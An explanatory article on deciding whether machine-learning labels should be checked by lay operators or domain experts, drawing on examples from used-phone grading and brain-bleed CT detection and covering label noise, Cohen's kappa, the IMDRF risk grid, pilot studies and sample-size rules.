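# Who should check a machine-learning label: choosing between lay operators and domain experts

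## What is being checked, and who can check it

A machine-learning model learns to sort data by training on examples that people have labelled, such as "crack" or "no crack". Training adjusts the model until it can propose labels, called predictions, for new data. Labels and predictions can both be wrong, so people check them. In this check, called validation, a reviewer looks at the data and accepts the label, corrects it, or refers it to someone better placed to judge. (A "validation set" is something different, a portion of data that engineers hold back for tuning a model.) Some reviewers have no background in the subject and work from a page of instructions, while others have spent years qualifying in it, and their time is scarce and expensive. Whoever builds or runs the system has to decide which kind of reviewer a given label needs.

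For example, a company that buys used phones online may make an offer before the phone arrives. The seller uploads photographs and a screenshot of the phone's diagnostic page. Warehouse staff then fill in a form recording where the scratches and cracks are, what model and storage capacity the screen shows, and whether a lock blocks the sale. *PhoneValue-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests machine-learning models that fill in this form. A wrong entry can move the offer by a full grade, costing either the seller or the buyer money.

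Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, ran a model on 2,960 head CT scans at the University Hospital of Würzburg to look for bleeding inside the skull. They cite death rates of up to 40% within thirty days for such bleeding, particularly when diagnosis or treatment is late.

A careful person with written instructions and some sample photographs can probably confirm a label of "scratch", but hardly anyone would ask that person to check a label on a brain scan. Intuition is enough to choose the checker in these two cases, but it is little help with those in between. It also makes it easy to overlook that "checking the model" can mean quite different jobs.

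### Training labels, test labels and live predictions

Training labels are the answers a model learns from, and there are usually far too many to check each one twice. In *A joint convolutional-recurrent neural network with an attention mechanism*, a project on brain bleeding, neuroradiologists (radiologists who specialise in the brain and spine) with more than ten years' experience labelled head scans slice by slice. There were too many scans for a second reader to review them all. The paper argues that the effort should go into the data used for tuning and testing, because deep-learning models tolerate non-systematic errors in training labels, such as an accidentally skipped slice.

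The word "non-systematic" is important here. Calcium deposits in the brain can look like blood on a CT scan, and they were a typical cause of false alarms in the Würzburg model. A reviewer who mistook every such deposit for blood would repeat the error hundreds of times, and the model would learn it. Light checking of training labels is therefore safe when reviewers' mistakes are random, but much less safe when a gap in their knowledge leads them to make the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

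Test labels are the answers against which engineers score the finished model. They are fewer than training labels, but each one matters more, since a wrong test label makes a good prediction count as bad or a bad one as good. Deng and colleagues kept the two sets strictly apart in the phone project, releasing 278,748 roughly captioned images for training and ranking models only on 335 orders that had passed a quality check. Eight warehouse-trained annotators built the labels under a written guideline. Two of them independently labelled a tenth of the material, and a senior inspector settled their disagreements by a set procedure. About 7.4% of the items with two labels needed the inspector's decision.

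Test labels make up the reference standard, which is the best available evidence of the true answer but can still be wrong. In Würzburg, the reference began with the ordinary written report, which a resident (a doctor in specialist training) drafts and a board-certified radiologist supervises. Another board-certified radiologist reviewed the cases where the report and the model disagreed. A scan with a bleed that both the report and the model missed can therefore count as a correct negative.

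Live predictions are the answers a model gives in use, and the reviewer checks them before anyone acts on them. Each prediction affects one particular patient or phone, often within minutes. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) studied emergency scans at Geneva University Hospitals. On-call residents read the scans first and a board-certified radiologist then verified them, with a commercial model running alongside. The phone trade has a looser arrangement. In the *PhoneQC* test (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a model may answer, abstain, or ask for human review. The paper reports the share of orders answered next to the score, because a model can look accurate by answering only the easy orders.

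The same person may be better at one of these jobs than at another. Experts used a web platform to label the public collection of brain scans in *The RSNA Intracranial Aneurysm (RSNA-ICA) Dataset (2026)*. The platform did not fully reproduce the conditions in a clinic, where radiologists have high-resolution monitors, thin image slices in several planes, and the patient's history and earlier scans. A specialist who labels a dataset may therefore have less information than a colleague in the clinic.

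### The range of reviewers

The least specialised checker is the lay operator, who has no professional training in the subject and works from written instructions. A trained operator also has no professional qualification but has been taught and tested on the one task; the warehouse annotators are close to this level. The next level is the general professional, who is qualified in the wider field but not in the exact question. Radiographers, who take the images, are an example when they interpret them. In *Deep learning-based segmentation of brain parenchyma and ventricular system in CT scans*, radiographers outlined the brain tissue and its fluid-filled chambers on 220 scans without obvious anomalies, and a radiologist verified the outlines.

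"Domain expert" should mean a specialist, someone with both qualifications and practice in the subject itself. A panel, at the far end of the range, is several specialists who judge the same case and resolve their differences. *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation* reports that sixty members of the American Society of Neuroradiology labelled the best-known public set of brain-bleed scans, but sixty people who divide up the work are a pool, not a panel, unless several of them judge each scan.

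Real projects mix these levels. The labelling team in *Understanding the performance and reliability of NLP tools* consisted of a consultant neurologist, a clinical fellow, a junior doctor, a laboratory scientist and a medical student. They first trained together on 115 files, meeting weekly to discuss discrepancies. Their task was to mark signs of stroke in written radiology reports, which is easier than finding them on a scan.

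People with the same job title can also differ widely in skill. In *Modality-Projection Universal Model for Comprehensive Full-Body Medical Imaging Segmentation (2024)*, six radiologists named the regions of the brain that contained blood. The three senior radiologists scored 100%, 92.9% and 85.7%. The three junior ones scored 71.4%, 75.0% and 57.1%, mostly because they overlooked a region or confused one with another. Three readers per group is too few for these figures to be more than indicative, but the gap is large for people in the same profession.

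Research papers use the word "expert" much more loosely than this. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 machine-learning publications with terms such as "domain expert" or "non-expert" in their titles. They found no explicit criteria for who counted as an expert in 51 of them. They tried to infer a definition from the study's design but could not for 29 papers. The definitions they could infer varied widely. The experts were board-certified dermatologists in one project, engineers with over ten years of machine maintenance experience in another, and three graduate students and one undergraduate in biology in a third.

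A credential can also be the wrong one for a label, and the domain experts can be people who don't hold it. Díaz and Smith describe a 2019 study by Patton and colleagues in which social-work graduate students and members of the local community labelled tweets that might predict violence. The community members recognised details of gang interactions that the students missed, although the students had formal training and the community members had coached them on the task.

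A larger survey found better reporting of annotator expertise. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. It counts expertise as reported in 86.5% of tasks, but that figure includes 1,061 tasks that need no special knowledge. Of the other 1,606 tasks, where expertise could matter, it was not reported for 361 (22%). That share fell from 34% in 2018–2021 to 20% in 2022–2025.

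Papers mentioned annotator training for only 18.7% of all the tasks, so in most papers a reader cannot tell a lay operator from a trained one. These numbers are uncertain, because two human readers who judged the level of expertise from the same paper agreed just 52% of the time. That low agreement also suggests that papers describe their reviewers vaguely.

### Misses, false alarms and prevalence

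A wrong label, or misclassification, is either a miss (a real problem labelled as absent) or a false alarm (a problem labelled where there is none). The Würzburg counts include both.

| | Bleeding present | No bleeding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the scan | 294 (hits) | 101 (false alarms) | 395 |
| Model does not flag it | 20 (misses) | 2,545 (correct negatives) | 2,565 |
| Total | 314 | 2,646 | 2,960 |

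The miss rate is the share of real problems that the model misses, here 20 out of 314, or 6.4%. The false-alarm rate is the share of problem-free cases that it flags, here 101 out of 2,646, or 3.8%. Medical papers usually give the complements of these rates, sensitivity (here 93.6%) and specificity (96.2%). Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the problem, here 314 out of 2,960, or 10.6%.

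Most of this doesn't show in the overall accuracy. The model was right on 95.9% of scans, but a program that never flagged anything would have been right on 89.4% while missing every bleed. The radiologists' reports also contained errors, with 15 misses and 3 false alarms when measured against the same reference. Tombach and colleagues found that the model caught 12 bleeds that the reports had missed or left out.

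When a reviewer checks live predictions, the share of flags that are false depends on prevalence. In the table, 101 of 395 flags are false, about one in four. Among 682 head-injury patients in *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, 38.4% of those with major trauma had a bleed, against 9.6% of those with minor trauma. If the Würzburg miss and false-alarm rates held in both groups, about 94 of every 100 flags would be real after major trauma and about 72 after minor trauma. At a prevalence of 1%, only 20 would be, so the reviewer would mostly be dismissing false alarms even though the model had not changed. In one study in the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, radiologists took a median of 1 minute 14 seconds longer over scans with a false alarm.

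### Agreement between reviewers

All these rates presuppose a reference standard. Often there is none, and the only available evidence is whether two reviewers give the same answer. The raw percentage of agreement flatters them, since two people who both say "no defect" nearly every time will agree nearly every time, whether or not they are looking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

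A kappa of 1 means the reviewers agree perfectly, and a kappa of 0 means they agree only as often as chance would predict. Chance agreement is calculated from how often each reviewer uses each label.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) works through a real case in which two veterinary eye specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each eye was healthy enough for the dog to breed. Both passed 52 eyes, both failed 1, and they disagreed on the other 7. Observed agreement is therefore 53 out of 60, or 0.883.

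The first examiner passed 58 eyes (0.967) and the second passed 53 (0.883). If they had passed eyes at random at those rates, both would have passed an eye with probability 0.967 × 0.883 = 0.854 and both would have failed it with probability 0.033 × 0.117 = 0.004, for a chance agreement of 0.858. The observed agreement was 0.883, so kappa is (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858), or about 0.18, which is rated "slight" or "poor" on common scales.

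Kowalska and colleagues next altered the data so that the examiners agreed on 27 passes and 26 fails and still split on 7. Observed agreement stayed at 0.883, but chance agreement dropped to 0.497 and kappa rose to 0.77. When one answer is rare, chance agreement is so high that a handful of disagreements takes up most of the gap between chance and perfect agreement.

The kappa of 0.18 reflects real disagreement between the examiners. At least one of them failed 8 of the left eyes, but both failed only one of those 8. Fails are the rare label and the one that matters, and two specialists of similar experience hardly agreed on them. The 88% overall agreement hid this. Kappa can still be high when a defect is rare. On the right eyes of the same dogs, fails were also uncommon, but the examiners disagreed on only one eye out of 58 and kappa was 0.91. It is safest to report kappa with the raw counts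 and to look separately at agreement on the rare label.

Kappa measures how consistent labels are, and consistent labels can still be wrong. James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus* that high agreement can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines. For example, two lay operators who follow the same mistaken instruction will have a high kappa.

### What sets the level of reviewer

Whether a label needs a lay operator, a panel, or a checker in between depends on its severity and its data difficulty. Severity is how bad the harm is if somebody acts on a wrong label. Data difficulty is how often competent people get the label wrong or disagree about it, given the information they are shown.

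Difficulty depends more on the particular question than on the field. The phone annotators reached a kappa of 0.94 on storage capacity, which the phone displays on its screen, and 0.81 on the severity of cosmetic damage. The Würzburg reports recorded bleeding in 95.2% of the scans that had it, but recorded blood in the brain's fluid-filled chambers in only 52 of the 73 scans that had it.

When severity and difficulty are both low, as with an obvious scratch, an operator can check the label. When both are high, as with a faint bleed, the label needs a specialist and perhaps more than one. The choice is harder when only one is high. If a label is easy to read but a mistake could kill someone, a second careful operator may add more than a specialist would. If a label is hard to judge but a mistake would do little harm, the expert's fee may exceed the loss the expert prevents.

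## Rating the harm a wrong label can do

A label does no harm until someone acts on it, so severity depends on the decision that follows. The label "bleeding" on a head scan might stop a doctor from giving a drug, move a patient up a queue, or add one to a research count. A project can rate the harm in four steps:

1. Name the decision that follows from the label and the person who makes it.
2. Trace a miss and a false alarm separately, each to its worst credible result.
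3. Assume that the label is wrong. Ask how likely the bad result then is, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a later check would catch the mistake first.
4. Give each error a harm class and keep the higher of the two.

"Credible" means that every step between the wrong label and the harm is something that happens in practice. Without that limit, a rater could connect almost any wrong label to a death by adding enough steps.

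The two errors should be rated separately because their consequences can be very different. In the used-phone trade, the label helps decide how much a company offers for a phone. If the label misses a crack, the company offers too much, but its staff can see the crack when the phone arrives. If the label wrongly indicates a crack, the company offers too little, and a seller who turns down the offer never sends the phone, so nobody finds the mistake. In both cases, the loss is part of the price of one phone.

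When a patient has a stroke, a doctor may have to decide whether to give a drug that dissolves clots. A missed bleed can lead the doctor to give the drug to someone it may kill. A false alarm can lead the doctor to withhold it from someone with a blocked artery, whose brain tissue is dying. Both harms are irreversible, and there is little time for a second look.

### Training labels: random and systematic errors

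These steps work for live predictions without changes, because a wrong live prediction affects a particular person or product. A training label has an effect only through the model, which also learns from thousands of other labels. If the errors in those labels are random, they mostly cancel out.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why. Suppose that every label has the same chance η of being the wrong one of two, whatever the example looks like. A model whose true error rate is *e* will then appear to have this error rate:

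$$\text{measured error} = e(1-\eta) + (1-e)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)e$$

With 10% of labels wrong, models with true error rates of 5% and 10% appear to have error rates of 14% and 18%. The better model still scores better, and on average it will as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. But the gap shrinks from five points to four, so detecting the difference takes more data.

An experiment in factory inspection fits this account. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios*, assembled over a million samples covering 351 kinds of product defect. Experts annotated only 15% of them in detail, and models proposed the other labels. When the researchers added random errors to 5% of the training labels, their detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding defects and marking them in the right place, fell by only 0.006. That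 figure is an average over all 351 kinds of defect, so it could hide a much larger loss on one that is rare and dangerous.

Systematic errors do more damage because a model can learn them. Suppose 8% of the scans in a training set show a calcium deposit and no bleed, but the reviewers labelled all of these as bleeding. A perfect model would agree with 92% of the labels, while a model that repeated the reviewers' mistake would agree with all of them. Training therefore favours the worse model, and adding more scans with the same mistake doesn't help.

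Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared the two kinds of error directly. Their model picks one of several fixed answers to a question about a text, such as which department should handle a support ticket. They corrupted some of the labels in its 2,818 training examples, then tested it on 1,065 items whose labels they left alone. When trained on uncorrupted labels, the model was right on 86.9% of these items.

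| Training labels corrupted | How the wrong label was chosen | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | At random | −0.2 points |
| 20% | At random | −3.4 points |
| 40% | At random | −8.7 points |
| 20% | Always the option most easily confused with the right one | −7.4 points |

Consistent confusion in a fifth of the labels did nearly as much damage as random errors in two fifths. The exact figures are tentative, since each comes from a single training run on text that a language model wrote. Khan and Misri also picked the confusable options based on how the model behaved on the test items, which may exaggerate the gap.

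Heart ultrasound shows a similar pattern. In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) added errors to the outlines of heart structures in their training images. Random errors, which could affect any structure, did little harm to the finished model. Systematic errors, such as always drawing the outlines too small, did clearly more. The model still performed well with moderate systematic errors, which in these tests meant up to half the labels. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites a much worse result from Oyen and colleagues, in which accuracy fell by as much as 20% when 20% of the labels had errors that favoured particular classes.

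In a factory, the most likely systematic error is a missed defect. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) cites evidence that human operators can miss up to 25% of certain types of defect. Many inspection models learn only from images of sound products, so each missed defect trains them to treat a defect as normal. The researchers simulated this by swapping images of defective items into the "normal" training set. The method that had been best at telling defective images from sound ones scored 89.2 out of 100 when trained on clean data, 87.3 with 4% contamination and 84.7 with 16%. Its score for locating the defect fell faster, from 91.4 to 81.9 with 4% contamination. Another method's location score barely changed, so the damage depends on the model as well as on the labels.

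How a project uses the model also matters. Jaus, Marinov and colleagues (*Good Enough?*, 2025) took four collections of abdominal CT scans, with between 100 and 5,200 cases each, and replaced the original organ outlines with automatic ones of varying quality. Models used directly after this training performed better when the outlines were better. The benefit levelled off as quality rose, and did so early in the largest collection, where the amount of data seemed to make up for imperfect labels.

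In pretraining, however, label quality made no consistent difference. Pretraining is a first round of training on a large dataset before a second round on a smaller, cleaner one. On the largest collection, the outlines' overlap with the originals ranged from 39 to 91 out of 100, yet the poor labels were about as useful for pretraining as much better ones. Jaus and colleagues estimate that outlining one large dataset by hand would take a radiologist over 12,000 hours. They conclude that experts should spend their time on the smaller dataset used in the second round. Because all the errors in this study came from models, the finding may not fully apply to lay operators' mistakes.

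For training labels, then, step 2 should start from a model that has learned the reviewers' habitual mistake and makes it with every patient.

### Test labels: faults that stay hidden

Wrong test labels are dangerous because they hide a model's faults from the people who decide whether to use it. The worst case is a mistake that appears in both the training and test labels. Cook and Klawa (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, put the same systematic errors into a model's training and test data. The model still appeared to perform well with up to 25% of the labels wrong. One author works for a labelling company, which has an interest in this result, but the mechanism is the same as in the calcium example.

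Programs produced many of the labels in public collections of chest X-rays by searching radiologists' written reports. These programs are unreliable with phrases such as "no evidence of pneumonia" or "cannot exclude effusion". *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a model can score well against such labels and then fail in practice, where the standard is agreement among radiologists.

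Even random labeling errors can badly distort a test score when the problem is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans show a bleed, and the test labels include all of these but also wrongly mark 1% of the other scans, or 99, as bleeds. A perfect model would flag only the 100 real bleeds and appear to miss the other 99, so its measured sensitivity would be about 50%. If 2,000 of the scans showed real bleeds, the same 1% error rate would leave its measured sensitivity at about 96%. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) uses simulations to study how this effect depends on prevalence.

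Comparisons between models are more robust to labelling errors. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) reports the relabelling of four well-known image collections used to test object detectors. The team found 60% more objects than the original labels in KITTI, a collection of street scenes, and 40% more in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Many of the added objects were small, partly hidden or in areas that the original labelling rules excluded. When the team counted only clear objects at least 40 pixels tall, the missing objects in KITTI fell from 57.4% of the original total to 2.4%. Models' scores changed considerably with the new labels, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

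A flawed test set may be good enough for choosing between two models but useless for deciding whether either is safe. If a test set is used to approve a model for use, its labels should have at least the same harm class as the model's live predictions.

### The medical regulators' grid

Medicine has a published scheme for the last of the four steps, in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. The scheme is a grid that combines the state of the patient's condition with the weight the software's output carries in a medical decision.

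A condition is critical if accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. A condition is serious if accuracy is important to avoid an unnecessary procedure such as a biopsy, or if timely treatment is important to prevent lasting damage, but a delay would not normally be disastrous. Non-serious conditions progress slowly and predictably and need only minor treatment.

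The output matters most when it is used to treat or diagnose, meaning that someone will act on it immediately or soon. It matters less when it "drives clinical management", for example by helping a clinician reach a diagnosis or by sorting patients by urgency. It matters least when it only informs clinicians, without prompting action in the near term.

| What the output does | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
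|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives management | III | II | I |
| Only informs | II | I | I |

IMDRF describes the impact of class I as low, II as medium, III as high and IV as very high. These names would work equally well for welds or phones. Software that distinguishes a bleed from a blocked artery in an acute stroke is in class IV, while software that helps a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat is in class II. If the manufacturer intends a product for several conditions, the highest of their classes applies.

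The grid classifies software but doesn't specify who should check a label. A class III label might be easy enough to read for a trained operator to check. The US regulator, the FDA, reproduces the grid on its page *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*, but the grid isn't a legal classification.

The people who use the software affect its class in one case. IMDRF counts a serious condition as critical if lay users will rely on the software without professional support. This is sensible for a regulator, but awkward for a project that wants to use the class to choose its reviewer, because the class would depend on that choice.

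IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), which supplements the grid, advises manufacturers to categorise the risk before they add any safeguards. A human reviewer is a safeguard, so a project should rate the harm without counting on the reviewer it is about to choose. Steps that would happen anyway, such as a surgeon's own examination, still count as later checks.

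IMDRF also notes that there is no broad agreement on how to estimate the probability that software will fail. It suggests setting this probability to 1 and then, if possible, using other factors to estimate the chance of harm. Step 3 of the procedure makes the same assumption, which keeps the harm rating separate from data difficulty, the measure of how often labels are wrong.

The 2025 document describes how an output leads to harm in more detail than the grid does. IMDRF says manufacturers should consider whether the user has time to review the output, how far the software acts without a person's approval, and whether it is a "single point of failure", with nothing else in place to prevent the harm. It compares patients who use pain-relief software alongside medication with patients who cannot take any other pain relief. The risk may be higher for patients with no alternative, even if the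 software is no more likely to fail.

Indirect harm also counts, including harm from a failure to act. One worked example is software that searches health records for people with prediabetes, an early warning of diabetes. Clinicians review everyone above a threshold and can catch false alarms, but they are not told about people below it, so missed cases can go unnoticed. IMDRF still considers the likely impact fairly low because prediabetes is not urgent and routine care offers other chances to notice it.

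### One model in two classes

In two of its examples, the 2014 document puts software that diagnoses a skin lesion as malignant or benign in class IV, and software whose pictures and measurements of a lesion supplement a clinician's other information in class III. A single model could be used in either way.

One clinic might use a model that labels photographs of moles as "suspicious" or "harmless", and treat the label as the diagnosis. A nurse takes the photograph, and patients with a "harmless" label go home. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary biopsy, with a small scar and some days of worry. A miss sends home a patient with melanoma, a skin cancer that can spread and kill, and perhaps nobody will look again until the mole has visibly changed. The miss is the worse error, so it determines the class. This use is class IV because the condition is critical and the output diagnoses it.

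In another clinic, a dermatologist examines every patient and treats the model's label as one more piece of information. A false alarm might still lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A miss does harm only if the dermatologist also overlooks the melanoma or trusts the label over their own judgement. The condition is as critical as before, but the label now only aids the diagnosis, so the class is III.

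The model makes the same errors at the same rate in both clinics, and only the decision that follows differs. If the second clinic ran short of dermatologists and began to send patients home on the label alone, the software would move into class IV even though its code had not changed. IMDRF advises manufacturers to reconsider the class whenever a change to the software alters its intended use.

### Rare but catastrophic harm

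The grid does not account for probability. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, treats risk as a combination of a harm's severity and its probability. The two approaches can produce very different results when a harm is catastrophic but rare. If a wrong label would kill someone once in a million cases, the average harm per label is tiny, but the grid could still put the software in its highest class.

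Averages work well for harms that are small and common. A phone trader can offset a loss on one phone with the profit on the next, and can estimate the cost of a wrong label with some confidence. A death can't be offset this way, and its probability is much harder to measure. If 3,000 checks pass without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million checks without a disaster. Few projects have that many, so a very low estimate often rests on someone's judgement.

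There is a good reason not to ignore probability altogether. If every label that could conceivably lead to a death went into the top class, experts would spend much of their time on cases that almost never matter, and patients with more urgent problems would wait longer. Requiring a credible path to a death removes some of these labels, but not all.

A project can reasonably class a harm by its consequence alone when nobody could undo the harm, no later step would catch the mistake, and there are too few cases to measure how often it happens. Nuclear inspectors also have to plan for failures that are very unlikely and very severe. If the project has enough records to estimate the probability, or if an independent check comes later, it may choose a lower class. It should then record the evidence for that choice, because a change in the workflow could remove the later check.

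## Measuring how difficult the data are

Difficulty depends more on the question than on the field, as the labels on phones and head scans showed. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, examined 200 machine-learning papers and found that projects in the same field could need very different levels of expertise. In their example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, but naming the breed takes some expertise.

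People without medical training can answer some questions about medical text. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten professional annotators with degrees in subjects such as law, computing and business followed a written guideline to mark the medical terms in texts and sort them into 22 types. Their agreement with one another scored 82 out of 100. Ke and colleagues argue that the task needs no medical expertise because the guideline and the explicit wording of the texts determine the answers. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the annotators' labels with clinicians' labels, since annotators who share a misunderstanding also agree.

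Two questions about the same document can differ just as much in difficulty. In *MAPLE* (2026), annotators picked out facts from medical articles. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was at least 0.93 for who funded a trial and for whether it was "blinded" (participants or staff did not know who got which treatment). It was only 0.44 for the comparator, the treatment against which a trial tests the new one, because trials of combined treatments don't always separate the two clearly. A project should therefore measure difficulty for each question it asks, and often for each kind of case, since labeling a hairline crack is a different problem from labeling a wide one.

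### Four sources of difficulty

A sign may be hard to see. Small solar panels in aerial photographs, for example, can lie in shadow or blend into the ground. Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, asked 24 geoinformatics students to find them. The students missed real panels more often than they marked false ones in every arrangement. Six of the students had an average of 22 months' experience in professional annotation projects. They did not do significantly better than the rest, but with only six, the study could easily have failed to detect a moderate benefit. Teams of three marked fewer false panels than individuals did but did not find significantly more real ones. Experts can help if they know where to look, though a sharper image or more time may help as much.

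Other signs, such as calcium deposits that look like blood on a head scan, are easy to see but mean nothing to someone who hasn't learned them. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2015) gave annotators yes-or-no questions about dog breeds in pictures that a model had got wrong. With a standard interface, they answered 28.5% of the questions incorrectly, compared with about 50% for guessing. A better interface cut the error rate to 23.8% and the time per picture from 4.1 to 1.68 seconds, but it did not replace the missing knowledge. Labels like these need an expert, or a trained lay operator if the knowledge is small enough to teach.

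Vague categories are a different problem. In one of the non-medical tasks in Ke and colleagues' collection, annotators sorted bills by type of spending. The guideline put drinks under "Food & Dining" and leisure venues under "Culture & Leisure". Three annotators put a bill from the "Leisure Tea House" under "Food & Dining", and two put it under "Culture & Leisure". One more line in the guideline would settle this, since no qualification would help an annotator choose between the two categories.

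Merging categories can also work. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how AI models respond when a user disputes their answer. Two expert annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether the model had apologised (kappa 0.91), but much less on which of four things had happened to its original claim (0.54). Where the experts agreed about the claim, an AI judge matched them in only 44.9% of cases. Merging the four outcomes into two, claim kept or claim dropped, raised the match rate to 85.2%. Merging is safe only if the merged categories would lead to the same decision.

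Finally, the data may not contain the answer. *PetFace* (2024), a collection of animal pictures, labelled colours and patterns by eye but took sex and breed from the source websites, because these could not be determined accurately from pictures alone. A reviewer in this position needs another view, a record or a test, or at least permission to answer "cannot tell". In *Of Mice and Mates* (2023), a study of mouse behaviour on video, the labelling technician could answer "Hidden" when a mouse's behaviour was out of view and "Tentative" when it was visible but uncertain. Keeping these answers separate shows whether a project needs better filming or a more skilled reviewer.

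More expertise helps mainly when the sign is hard to see or takes learned knowledge to recognise. If a category is vague or information is missing, an expert can still answer, but only by using a personal definition or guessing. In *Is one annotation enough?* (2022), six annotators, five of them domain experts, sorted cropped photographs of pigs' tails into uninjured, healed but shortened, freshly wounded and not visible. Their agreement stayed at around 50%, which doesn't show whether the photographs or the categories caused the disagreement. Unsure annotators also had to pick the more probable class, so the labels don't show who was guessing.

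### A pilot with operators and experts

A pilot study can measure the difficulty and help to find its source before a project commits to a type of reviewer. It has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of cases and add extra rare and borderline ones.
2. Have several operators and several experts label every case independently, with the information and time they would have in real work.
3. Settle a reference standard for each case.
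4. Compare the operators' and experts' miss and false-alarm rates for each type of case.
5. Revise the instructions and repeat with fresh cases.

The extra cases are necessary because a random sample contains few important cases. If 1% of products are defective, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten defects, including perhaps one difficult one. Old complaints, returned goods and cases that earlier reviewers referred are good sources of more.

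However, an enriched sample distorts overall error rates. Suppose operators miss 2% of wide cracks and 30% of hairline cracks. If half the cracks in the pilot are hairline, operators will miss 16% of all cracks. If only one in ten is hairline in the factory, they will miss 4.8% there. The pilot's results should therefore include a separate rate for each type of crack, and an overall rate weighted by how often each type occurs in real work.

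Reviewers may also behave differently when targets are common. Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues spread the same number of solar panels over either 0.15 or 4 square kilometres, and the students' marks were more often false in the sparser area. The last round of a pilot should therefore use an ordinary mix of cases.

Somebody should look for gaps in the instructions before experts start work. *Thomson* (2026) recommends first screening the draft guideline against a checklist. Otherwise, the project pays experts to discover that they interpret the same instruction differently.

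An expert whose own labels become the reference standard in step 3 will appear to make no mistakes, so the standard should come from other people or, better, from evidence that the reviewers didn't have, such as the phone itself or a biopsy result. For the solar panels, one expert marked the images and a second person reviewed the marks. Four specialists who knew the area then reviewed them again until all four agreed. If the people setting the standard can't agree on a case, the project should record it as unsettled, because dropping it would make the task look easier than it is.

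In step 4, the pattern of errors gives clues to the source of the difficulty:

| What the pilot shows | Likely source | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and experts both overlook the sign, but accept it once someone points it out | Hard to see | Better images, more time, a second reader |
| Experts agree with one another, while operators repeat the same mistake | Learned knowledge | Training, or an expert |
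| Experts disagree and cite different readings of the instructions | Vague categories | Clearer rules or merged categories |
| Experts disagree or decline to answer until they get more evidence | Missing information | Another view or test, a "cannot tell" answer |

One label can have several of these sources at once, so it helps to ask reviewers about them directly. For *Bugs in the Data* (2022), a check of the animal pictures in the ImageNet collection, experts answered separate questions about whether the label was right and whether the picture was too blurry to identify the animal. Bird experts also named the exact species where they could, because a class such as "kite" covers many species.

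Revising the instructions can make a large difference. Ke and colleagues first gave about 50 items from each task to all ten annotators, collected their questions, issued a single set of answers and rewrote the guideline. In *Applicability Condition Extraction for Therapeutic Drug-Disease Relations* (2026), two graduate students labelled medical abstracts in batches of 200. A third person settled their disagreements, and the students saw the corrected answers before the next batch. Their agreement rose from 61% to 86% by the final batch. Some of that rise may reflect the students learning the third person's preferences, which is a reason to check their labels against a reference standard too.

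In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) rewrote the rules for a task from a political science study, adding clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that can handle more than two reviewers. They labelled the same texts both times, so familiarity may explain part of the gain. Testing the new rules on fresh cases would avoid that problem.

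When another revision no longer narrows the gap between operators and experts, the remaining gap is the one that matters for choosing a reviewer.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose an operator checks 300 products that all have a defect and misses none. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* defects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains credible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

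$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the rule of three appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for a small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. With 300 defects and no misses, the upper bound is about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. One miss in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three misses raise it to about 2.6%.

The *n* in this rule counts true defects, not all the items that the operator looked at. At a prevalence of 1%, a purely random sample would need about 30,000 items to contain 300 defects, which is the main practical reason to enrich it. The rule also applies to each type of case separately. If only 20 of the 300 defects were hairline cracks, a perfect score on those 20 still allows a miss rate of about 14%. (The shortcut gives 15%, because it is less exact for small samples.)

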